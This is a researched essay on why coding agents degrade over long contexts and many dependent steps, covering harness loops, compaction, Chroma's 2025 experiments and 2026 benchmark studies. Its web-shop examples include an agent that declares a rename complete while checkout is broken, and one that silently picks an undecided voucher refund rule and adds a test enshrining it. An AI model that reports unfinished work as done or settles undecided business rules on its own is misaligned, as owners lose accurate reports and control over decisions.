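# Context rot and greppable codebases: how the failures of coding agents shape team engineering rules

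## What a coding agent can see, and three ways its work goes wrong

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools to search, read and edit a program's files and run commands. Popular examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The software developer Simon Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, writes that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". They do well on short, well-defined tasks but go wrong on long ones in ways that programmers have come to recognise. Engineering teams have responded with rules about how long to let an agent run, what to write down before it starts, how to name things in code and how to lay out a repository (the folder that holds a program's files and their change history).

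Context rot is a model's loss of reliability as its input grows, even when there is room for more. Code is greppable if a plain text search for a name finds every place where the program defines or uses what it names. Context rot and greppability matter because of how an agent gets its information.

### The agent loop

Suppose a web shop's basket total still includes an item's discount after the customer removes that item. A programmer opens a coding agent, describes the bug in one sentence and asks for a fix.

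The model can only produce text. Everything else is the work of the harness, the software and rules around the model: its tools, prompts, checks and context management. As Willison, in *How coding agents work*, explains, the harness tells the model which tools exist and how to ask for one. When the model's output contains such a request, the harness picks it out, runs the tool and sends the result back. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle at OpenAI. Each response from the model is either a tool request or a final message. After a tool request, the harness appends the tool's output to the prompt and calls the model again. For the basket bug the loop might run like this:

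1. The harness sends the first prompt. It contains the system prompt (standing instructions from the agent's maker, with descriptions of the tools), the team's instruction file and the programmer's sentence.
2. The model requests a run of the shop's tests. The harness runs them and returns the log, which shows one failure.
3. The model requests a search for `basket_total` with grep, a program that prints every line in a set of files matching a given text pattern. The search returns a list of lines and the files they come from.
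4. The model requests those files, and then others that they refer to. The harness returns their contents.
5. The model requests a change to `basket.py`, and the harness writes it to disk.
6. The model requests the tests again. A different test now fails, so the model requests a second change and a third test run, and everything passes.
7. The model produces a short summary with no tool request in it, and the loop ends.

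Real tasks usually take more steps. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded the number of turns per task on *SWE-Bench*, a collection of programming tasks built from real bug reports in open-source projects. The median was 39 to 42 turns for the model Nemotron-3 30B and 70 to 74 for the larger Nemotron-3 550B.

Step 3 matters because the agent works from the files its searches lead it to, not from the whole program. Some tools instead search a vector index, which stores fragments of text as lists of numbers so that a program can find them by similarity of meaning. A vector index can connect the words "money back" to a function named `refund`, which grep cannot do. But someone has to update the index as the code changes, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists stale indexes among the problems Claude Code avoids by searching the files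 directly.

### What fills the context

Language models are stateless. Each call starts from what Willison calls a blank slate, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation every time. The model's input for the second change in step 6 therefore includes the first test log, the search results, every file from step 4, and the old text of `basket.py`, which the harness has since changed on disk. Harnesses mostly leave earlier parts of the conversation unchanged, so the outdated copy stays, with the change recorded further down.

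The unit of measurement here is the token, the unit in which a model reads and writes text, often a short word or part of one. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take into account at once, and the context is everything in that window at a given moment: instructions, conversation, file contents and tool output. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative counts for a small bug fix in Claude Code: 4,200 tokens for the system prompt, 1,800 for the project's instruction file, 1,100 to 2,400 for each file and 1,200 for a test log. With those counts rounded off, the basket bug comes to this:

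| Item | Tokens (illustrative) | Share of a 200,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,000 | 2% |
| Instruction file | 2,000 | 1% |
| Ten files, 2,000 each | 20,000 | 10% |
| Three test logs, 1,000 each | 3,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 29,000 | 14.5% |

The programmer's sentence is too short to show up. The model's text and edits would add a little more. A window of 200,000 tokens holds about 500 pages, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, so this small fix takes up about 70. I use 200,000 because it is a convenient round number. The same page lists 1 million tokens for current models in Claude Code, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model.

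Fixing one small bug therefore uses only a small part of the window. But if the programmer fixes more bugs of the same size in the same conversation, each one adds another 23,000 tokens of files and logs, and the ninth no longer fits into 200,000 tokens.

Files also take up most of the space in measured runs. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) found that reading files and directories accounted for 76.1% of the token costs of a simple agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that tool output made up the largest share of the context when newer systems were in real use.

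The model processes all this material again at every step. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) writes the total input of a run with *T* model calls as

$$\text{InputTok} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left|(Q, A_1, O_1, \ldots, A_{t-1}, O_{t-1})\right|$$

where *Q* is the task, each *A* is something the model produced, each *O* is the tool result that came back, and the bars count tokens. In the basket example, suppose the thirteen results arrive one at a time: a test log, the ten files and two more logs. Leave out the search results and the model's own text. The first call then has 6,000 tokens of input, the second 7,000, the third 9,000, and so on up to 29,000 at the fourteenth. The sum is 250,000, more than eight times the material that the agent collected.

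Providers reduce the cost by caching, or storing, the computation for the part of a prompt that hasn't changed. Bolin notes that the work of running the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for input from the cache, so the 250,000 tokens would cost roughly 30 cents instead of two dollars. But caching doesn't remove anything from the context. At the last call the context still contains all 29,000 tokens, and in a long conversation, as He and colleagues describe it, the relevant parts compete with stale and redundant ones.

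### Sessions, compaction and subagents

A session is one continuous run of an agent. A new session starts without the earlier conversation and has only what the harness loads into the context every time, most importantly the instruction file, which is kept in the repository and usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

When a session approaches the limit of the window, the harness can continue by compaction, which replaces the long conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. After compaction, Claude Code also rereads up to five of the files it has worked with, according to a related Anthropic page, and reloads the full instruction file from the project's main folder. A rule in that file therefore survives compaction, while the same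 rule typed into the chat early in the session may be lost.

Another way to save space is to use a subagent, a second agent that does part of a task in its own context and returns only a result. In Anthropic's worked example, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. This keeps the main agent's context small, but the main agent cannot directly see what the subagent read or failed to find.

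### Three failures in one web shop

Most sessions go reasonably well. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users working with coding agents, had a language model rate how far each session met the user's request, and 87.5% scored 50 or more. The fifty worst sessions scored between 2 and 15. These ratings are based on the record of the session, so they can miss mistakes that are discovered only after it ends.

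Suppose the programmer keeps the basket session open and moves on to a larger job, refunds. Early in the day, the programmer told the agent to store all amounts of money as whole cents, because decimal fractions cause rounding errors. Dozens of files later, the agent no longer follows that instruction and writes a refund function that calculates in decimal euros.

This can happen because compaction dropped the sentence, or because the model fails to follow it even though it is still in the context. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) is relevant to the second possibility, because it tested an instruction kept in an instruction file. With each additional function the agent wrote in a session, the odds that it followed the instruction fell by about 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that starts out following a rule 90% of the time would follow it about 83%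 of the time after ten functions. The decline was uneven. In runs with any lapse, the first typically came at the fourth function, but the agent still followed the instruction 55% of the time afterwards, so it hadn't dropped the rule entirely. In 2025, the company Chroma tested a separate question, how much of such a decline comes from the length of the input alone.

The second problem with the refund job is that the programmer only asked for refunds, and nobody at the shop has decided how vouchers affect them. Suppose a customer buys three items for €60, pays €50 after a €10 voucher, and returns an item priced at €20. The shop could refund the full €20, or spread the voucher over the three items and refund €16.67. If the voucher was valid only for purchases above €50, the shop could also withdraw it and refund €10. The agent picks €16.67, writes the function, and adds a passing test that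 expects that amount.

This is an unmade decision, a choice the task requires but no person has made or written down. A larger context window or a better memory would not have helped, because there was no decision to remember. Such requests are common enough that *SWE-chat* has a category for the people who make them, "vague requesters", who leave tasks underspecified and let the agent decide. The most common type of user, though, is the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's output in detail.

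In the last failure, the agent misses code that it needs to change. The shop keeps a separate database table of orders for each country, such as `orders_de` and `orders_fr`. The programmer asks the agent to rename `orders_de` to `orders_germany`. The agent runs grep for the old name, finds it in the file that creates the table and in a sales report, and changes both. The checkout code also uses the table, but grep doesn't find it because the code builds the name at run time by joining `"orders_"` to a country code. German customers can no longer pay, but the tests use French orders, so they pass and the agent reports that the job is complete.

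The search output looked complete even though it was missing a line. Because search output doesn't show such gaps, some teams now have rules for names that a text search can find.

### Damage to the conversation and damage to the repository

A coding agent's work leaves traces in both the conversation and the files, and mistakes in these two places need different remedies.

Damage to the conversation is any problem with the context that misleads later steps, such as an instruction dropped during compaction, a wrong conclusion from an hour ago, an outdated copy of a file, or the logs of a failed attempt. A fresh session removes all of it, since the model keeps nothing between calls. Damage to the repository is anything in the files that is wrong or was never agreed on, and it remains when a fresh session starts. Conversely, Anthropic points out that switching to another branch (a parallel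 version of the code) changes the files the agent sees but not the conversation.

Damage to the repository remains until someone notices it and undoes it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it and can restore that copy on request, but this does not cover changes to databases or running systems. Until someone notices the damage, it can spread, because an agent learns how a program works by reading its code. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, makes the related point that a team should ask how well its existing code serves as context.

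A fresh session would affect each of the three mistakes in the web shop differently. If the programmer repeats the rule about whole cents at the start, the rule is recent in the new agent's context again. But the decimal refund function is still in the repository, and the agent may copy its decimals if it looks there for an example of how the shop handles money.

Starting a fresh session helps less with the renamed table. It removes the false belief that the job is complete, but a new search for `orders_de` still misses the checkout code because of how that code builds the name.

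With the voucher, starting a new conversation can make matters worse. Any sign that the agent itself chose €16.67 was only in the old conversation. The next agent or programmer finds a working function and a passing test, and has no reason to suspect that the shop never chose the rule.

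## Chroma's 2025 experiments on input length

The phrase "context rot" began as a programmer's complaint about coding agents. On 18 June 2025, Willison (2025) recorded a comment from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and credited its author, a user called Workaccount2, with coining the term. Workaccount2 was replying to someone whose agent had hit a build error, switched to another library instead of fixing it, then hit a second error and switched back. "They poison their own context. Maybe you can call it context rot," Workaccount2 wrote, adding that output gets worse as the context grows, especially when it is full of distractions and dead ends. Workaccount2 reported that with Gemini 2.5 the decline showed at around 100,000 tokens even if the context was good, and worked around it by having the model write a summary and giving that to a fresh instance.

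The term "context rot" predates Chroma's report, which came out on 14 July, almost four weeks after Willison's post. Some sources nevertheless credit the company with the term, including hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), notes on a talk by the Chroma researcher Kelly Hong. By 29 June, Willison was already using it in *How to Fix Your Context* (2025) for four problems that the writer Drew Breunig had described, such as an error that enters the context and the model then keeps referring to.

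The comment combines two complaints, one about length and one about messiness, since long agent conversations are usually also messy. Chroma tried to measure the effect of length separately.

### Keeping the task the same

In Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out a small amount of relevant text for a model to read, so the company benefits if long inputs look unreliable. But it published its code, and researchers elsewhere have found similar declines.

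In many tests, the task gets harder as the input gets longer. In GraphWalks, for example, a model has to trace connections through a network, and a longer input means a larger network. Chroma's researchers instead mostly kept the question and answer the same and changed the amount of text around them.

Chroma's main method was the "needle in a haystack" test, in which the tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long document and asks the model about it. Models were already close to perfect on the usual version, but its questions share most of their words with the needle. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, removes this overlap. For example, a model asked who has been to Helsinki has to infer the answer from a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Scores on NoLiMa fall considerably as the input grows. However, Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's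 needle-question pairs also require outside knowledge, in this case that the museum is in Helsinki.

Chroma therefore wrote needles that required no such knowledge. The haystacks were either research papers or essays by the investor Paul Graham. For each version of the test, the researchers tested 8 input lengths and 11 needle positions. This came to 194,480 model calls, and the model refused to try in only 69 of them. GPT-4.1 graded the answers after the researchers adjusted its instructions until its grades matched those of human graders more than 99% of the time.

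### Vague questions and near misses

One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The researchers wrote eight needles that answered it, some close to the question's wording and some further away. They measured closeness by turning the question and the needle into lists of numbers, *q* and *n*, and taking the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, n) = \frac{q \cdot n}{\|q\|\,\|n\|}$$

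A value near 1 means the two texts are very similar. The needles for this question had values from 0.445 to 0.775, averaged over five embedding models (the programs that produce the numbers).

With short inputs, the better models found even the needles that only loosely matched the question. As the haystack grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the ones that matched closely. The models could evidently connect each question with its answer, so the pairs became too difficult only when there was enough other text.

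The next experiment added distractors, which are sentences on the right subject that don't answer the question. In the true needle, the classmate's best tip was to write every week. One distractor was "The best writing tip I received from my college professor was to write everyday." Another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some distractors did more harm than others, and these differences grew with the length of the input.

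Models also failed in different ways. Claude models often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a wrong answer confidently. Chroma counts both as failures, but a coding agent that reports a missing rule can search again, whereas one that has picked the wrong rule will write code that follows it.

Chroma also checked whether a needle is harder to find when it resembles the text around it. The resemblance made the needle harder to find in the Graham essays but made hardly any difference in the research papers. The researchers drew no general conclusion from two collections of text.

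Across the 18 models, accuracy was better when the haystack's sentences were shuffled into random order. This is surprising, because one would expect a sentence about writing advice to stand out more in a coherent essay. The improvement was slight, according to the notes on Hong's talk. Chroma suggests that the structure of a text may affect how models distribute their attention, but offers no further explanation.

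### Chat histories and repeated words

Chroma's most practical comparison used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Models received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did considerably better with the short version. Letting models reason at length before answering helped in both conditions but did not close the gap.

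In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4 had to count the days between attending a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes. It wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates.

This comparison resembles the choice programmers face between continuing a long session and starting a fresh one with the few facts that matter. It doesn't isolate the effect of length, though, because with the full history the model has to find the relevant parts as well as reason about them, and some of the other conversations act as distractors.

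The last task was to copy a text exactly, which required no search. Each text repeated one word, such as "apple", with a variant, such as "apples", inserted once. The texts ran from 25 to 10,000 words. The score was based on how many single-character changes would turn the output into the original. All the models got worse as the texts grew. Given 5,000 words of "golden", Qwen3-8B wrote about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced strings of unrelated characters, and some models repeated the word until they reached their output limit.

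Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of these tasks, sometimes because it might be reproducing copyrighted text. Chroma left refusals out of the scores, so the curves somewhat overstate how reliable the models would be for someone who needed the copy. The output in this test also grows with the input, so the experiment can't separate the difficulty of reading a long text from the difficulty of writing one.

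### Does position matter?

In the needle tests, the needle's position in the haystack made no notable difference. This was surprising because an influential earlier paper, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), had found that position mattered. It gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. It also had models look up entries in a long list of keys and values. As *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) summarises the results, accuracy was worst when the information was in the middle and better near the beginning or end.

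Other tests have found different effects of position. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with the most recent text. On long inputs, they often did better with text in the middle than at the beginning. In Chroma's copying task, models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came early. The common advice to put important instructions at the start or end of a prompt therefore has weak support as a general rule.

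The older effect, at least, has a tested explanation. *Found in the Middle* (2024) traced it to a bias in attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the tokens it has read. Correcting for the bias in a small model let it use documents in the middle again.

### Possible causes

Chroma did not offer a cause for the decline with length. A popular explanation is that attention gets spread too thinly. A model gives each token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For a needle with score $s^*$, the weight is

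$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where the sum covers all the other tokens. Suppose that each token of filler has a score of 0, and treat the needle as a single token. A needle that closely matches the question might score 12, and a loosely worded one 9. Add a rival, a token with the same score as the needle, and the needle's share of attention is as follows:

| Needle's score (illustrative) | 1,000 filler tokens | 32,000 filler tokens | 32,000 filler tokens and one rival |
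|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99% | 84% | 46% |
| 9 | 89% | 20% | 17% |

The pattern resembles Chroma's results. Both needles are easy to retrieve from a short text. Added length reduces retrieval of the loosely worded needle much more, and one good distractor reduces retrieval of the closely worded needle more than 31,000 tokens of filler do. Real models combine many such calculations, so this only shows that the explanation is plausible.

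Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how well five small open models could recall a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." On one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. When Liu filled the same space with statements of the same form, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Across all five models, the attention left on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss in accuracy, and length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not change the attention directly, so these are correlations.

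The experiment also has a weakness as a test of distractors. Most of the loss came from statements that gave the same river a different code, so the experiment most clearly shows the harm done by contradictions. If the context contains two codes for the river and nothing marks one as correct, even a careful human reader couldn't tell which to give. Same-form statements about other things did very little harm, though Liu could measure that only in contexts of about 2,000 tokens or less.

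A model can also fail after finding the right information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question. They separately asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

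Du and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction. They replaced the filler with blank space and, in another version, masked it so that the model could not attend to it and only the distance between facts and question remained. Accuracy still fell. With 30,000 masked tokens, two small models lost between 7.9 and 50 percentage points, depending on the task. Larger commercial models, which they tested only with blank space, mostly lost less, and Gemini 2.0 improved on one set of mathematics problems.

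Liu disputes that masking measures the effect of length, because masking leaves a long gap in the position numbering that never occurs in training. In Liu's recall task at 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered the score by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Blank space is also an unusual input, and in Liu's test on general knowledge questions it lowered scores far more than ordinary text did. One of Du and colleagues' own results fits this criticism. On programming problems, Llama's score fell 50 points with masked filler but only 19.4 with blank space.

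However, the losses with ordinary essay text remain, and they occurred even when recall was nearly perfect. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning, as opposed to recall.

Training is another possible cause. Du and colleagues link their results to earlier work suggesting that models get too little practice with widely separated text. The drop in performance from masking is consistent with this, but the evidence is indirect because neither team varied the training data.

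Du and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model recited the relevant facts and then solved the problem in a new, short prompt containing only those facts. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The remedy is much like Workaccount2's habit of starting again from a summary, and it has the same weakness, since the model can't use anything the recitation left out.

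### From essays to code

Chroma did not test programming, so applying its results to a repository is inference. But code does contain a lot of text that could act as distractors. If the web shop has separate refund functions for Germany and France, they may differ in only one line, about as little as the professor and classmate in Chroma's example. An agent working on the German rules could then take a detail from the French ones.

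The outdated copies of `basket.py` left in the context are closer to Liu's contradictions. Unlike the conflict over the river's code, this one has an answer, because the newest copy is the right one. But Liu cites earlier research in which models got worse at recalling the latest value of something the more often it had changed. Reading the file again at least puts a current copy at the end of the context.

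*FronTalk* (2026) tested models on a programming task, building websites over several rounds of requests, with contexts that could exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 did well in early rounds and much worse in later ones, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the length relatively well. In a check on 12 conversations, limiting Claude's context, even to 10,000 tokens, improved its results.

*The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) cites an older, more dramatic result in which a strong model's score on a software engineering benchmark fell from 29% to 3% as the input grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

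Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on several kinds of long task in *ATLAS*. The code tasks came from LongCodeBench, in which models answer multiple-choice questions about repositories and write fixes. As inputs got longer, many models' scores fell less on these tasks than on finding information in ordinary text. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, retrieval scores had almost no correlation with code scores (0.07, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A needle test is therefore a poor way to choose a coding model, and a team can't use the size of a decline in Chroma's charts to predict how much worse its agent will get.

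### Long inputs in 2026

The models that Chroma tested are now old, and retrieval has improved greatly since. A common test is the eight-needle version of MRCR, in which a long conversation contains eight very similar requests and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. The other seven are distractors by design. The following scores, for inputs of up to about a million tokens, come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), published in March, and from OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra:

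| Model | Input length (tokens) | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | OpenAI |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at picking one passage out of eight similar ones in inputs of between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, so this task is close to solved for that model.

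Models still do worse on longer inputs when a task requires more than finding a passage. On GraphWalks, which involves exploring a network outwards from a starting point, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to Agentpedia. The older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Some of this drop occurs because the network grows with the input, which makes the task harder.

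Models also differ widely. When Huang and colleagues extended their tests from 128,000 to a million tokens, the overall score fell by 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning, with an average of 24.3%. Part of the decline arose because the testers cut the middle out of any input that was too long for a model's window.

An agent also has to decide what to look for and when to stop. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four leading models on long research tasks in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* and found that they gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers well before the context window was full. Context length may not be the main reason an agent gets worse over a long job, since *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) attributes the decline in its tests to the number of dependent steps.

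## An experiment that separates long inputs from long tasks

When a coding agent goes wrong late in a job, the cause could be its long context or the many steps it has taken that rely on earlier ones. A team can shorten the context by removing text, but if the number of steps is the problem, it needs shorter tasks or more checks along the way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, published in September 2026 by Shubhra Mittal, an engineer at Microsoft AI, tries to tell the two causes apart.

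### The arithmetic of dependent steps

Mittal starts from a simple model. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *r*, regardless of what happened before, and the task needs *H* successful steps in a row. The whole task then succeeds with probability

$$P = r^H$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes about 90%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same formula for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level *s*:

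$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln r}$$

For even odds of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Mittal is pessimistic because any *r* below 1 leads to failure on a long enough task, while Sinha and colleagues are optimistic because a small improvement in an already accurate model makes much longer tasks possible. Both conclusions follow from the formula, but it assumes that *r* stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

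### The same steps, delivered in three ways

Mittal ran nine models on four artificial tasks and analysed 10,664 runs. A program computed the correct answers, so no model had to grade another. In one task, the model tracks several account balances through a series of operations. In another, it follows a variable through successive assignments with distractors in between. In a third, it makes a series of edits to a short string. In the fourth, a tool-use task, the agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting one node at a time. Each result identifies the next node, so the agent can't plan the route in advance.

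For the first three tasks, Mittal kept the operations the same and changed how the model received them:

| Regime | What the model receives | Slope | Change in the odds of success when the steps double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the whole conversation so far | -0.44 | -36% |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with a carried-over state and only recent history | -0.69 | -50% |
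| Padded | All operations in a single turn | -0.40 | -33% |

The slope is the change in the logarithm of the odds of success each time the number of steps doubles. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at two steps would succeed about 61% of the time at 32 steps with the natural slope, and 36% with the compressed one.

Shortening the context made the decline steeper, by far more than chance would explain, whereas it should have helped if a long context were the cause. In the padded condition, scores started lower but declined at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that in the natural condition, so the back-and-forth of a conversation doesn't seem to be the cause either. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps drives the decline.

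The experiment shows that agents can fail over many steps even when the context is short. It didn't test whether long contexts also cause failures, since thirty-two short operations probably fill a few thousand tokens at most, compared with 113,000 in Chroma's chat histories.

The compressed regime also shortens the conversation crudely, by dropping the oldest turns regardless of what they contain. If the carried-over balance is wrong, the operations needed to recalculate it may be gone. The result is a good reason not to cut history by age alone, but a careful summary that keeps what later steps need might do better.

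### A steep fall in the tool-use task

Mittal's most dramatic results come from the tool-use task. This table gives the share of runs that succeeded:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
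| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

The paper's text puts eight of the nine models at or near a perfect score at two steps, but the table shows seven. Every value is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each cell probably represents 15 runs. With so few runs, Qwen2.5-7B's odd rise from 7% to 33% could be chance. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The three proprietary ones, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were cheap even when new.

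The better models' success rates fall faster than the formula predicts. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs at 8 steps, so a constant *r* would predict 0.87 squared, or 76%, at 16 steps, but the actual rate was 13%. Across all tasks, Mittal found that the formula's curve was the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then dropped. Formatting was part of the problem, since 21% of runs contained output that the harness couldn't read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer tasks. A harness that rejects such output and prompts the model again might prevent some of these failures.

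From an average *r* of 0.61, Mittal also projects success rates of 42% at 8 steps, 30% at 30 and 24% at 100. But 0.61 to the 8th power is 0.02. No other single value of *r* fits either, because 42% at 8 steps requires about 0.90 and 24% at 100 steps requires about 0.986.

The numbers would make sense as averages of separate curves for the 36 combinations, though the paper doesn't describe such averaging. For example, if *r* were 1 in half of the combinations and 0.22 in the rest, the average *r* would be 0.61, but average success after eight steps would be 50%. If the numbers were averaged this way, the 24% at 100 steps comes almost entirely from a minority of combinations in which the model hardly ever makes a mistake, so it would be a poor forecast for any particular agent.

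Some evidence from real coding work supports Mittal's emphasis on steps. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined runs of Claude Code, Codex and two other families of coding agents on 200 programming tasks. Long chains of steps and "dead" steps, which made no progress, had the strongest correlations with failure, followed by trouble with the context window. Harder tasks also need more steps, though, so the correlation doesn't show that the steps caused the failures.

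### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula treats each step as independent of earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that requires little except careful execution. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

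To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers in the conversation. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When the researchers inserted wrong answers instead, the large models became less accurate too, and accuracy fell further with more wrong answers.

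Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its input, and after a long list of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. Asking the models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier history reduced it.

This seems to contradict Mittal's finding that less history makes things worse. The results may differ because of what the removed text contained. Removing old mistakes can help, but removing information the model still needs does harm, and a harness that cuts by age removes both.

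Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Current coding agents mostly use reasoning models, so the effect may be weaker in them than the original experiment suggests. Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The formula gives an *r* of about 0.9999 for GPT-5's result. Mittal's average was 0.61, so *r* depends heavily on the task and the model.

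Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. This could be self-conditioning, but a wrong balance can also make every later balance wrong, even if the model does each later addition correctly. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each addition against the model's previous total, even when that total was wrong.

Even a short conversation can go wrong if the user supplies the task in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split up complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from 90% with the complete instruction to 65% when it came in pieces.

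The drop appeared even in conversations of two turns, so neither a long context nor a long chain of steps can be the whole explanation. Performance in the best runs declined only a little. The main change was a much wider gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same task. According to Laban and colleagues, models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on that solution when new information arrived.

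The experiment used ordinary conversations, not agents that can run tests. But a programmer is in a similar position when they mention halfway through the refund job that some customers pay in Swiss francs, because the agent has already written code that assumes euros. It may be better to start a new session with the complete request than to keep correcting the old one.

### What each remedy loses

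The usual remedies keep material out of the main agent's context. Each one risks losing something that a later step needs.

In the mildest method, the harness deletes the results of early tool calls and keeps the rest of the conversation. Anthropic, in its September 2025 guidance, calls this one of the safest forms of compaction, since an agent rarely needs the raw result of a much earlier call. If it does, it can usually run the tool again, though it can't easily recreate a test log from before it changed the code.

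Outdated copies of files need a different treatment. In a test by Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *CORVUS*, 26% of the file reads by an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 were repeats, and each added another copy to the conversation. CORVUS, their modified harness, works as follows:

1. When the agent requests a file, the harness adds the file's name to a list and puts only a short marker in the conversation.
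2. Before each model call, the harness reads all the listed files from disk.
3. It places their current contents at the end of the prompt, so the model sees one up-to-date copy of each.

The team tested this on 573 programming tasks with four models. Average input per task fell by 9% to 50%, and the final prompts were 15% to 32% shorter. The share of tasks solved rose or fell by less than 1.4 percentage points.

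On 382 of the tasks, Zheng and colleagues also compared CORVUS with other methods, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Method | Model calls per task | Input tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 41.5 | 1.45 million | 39.9% |
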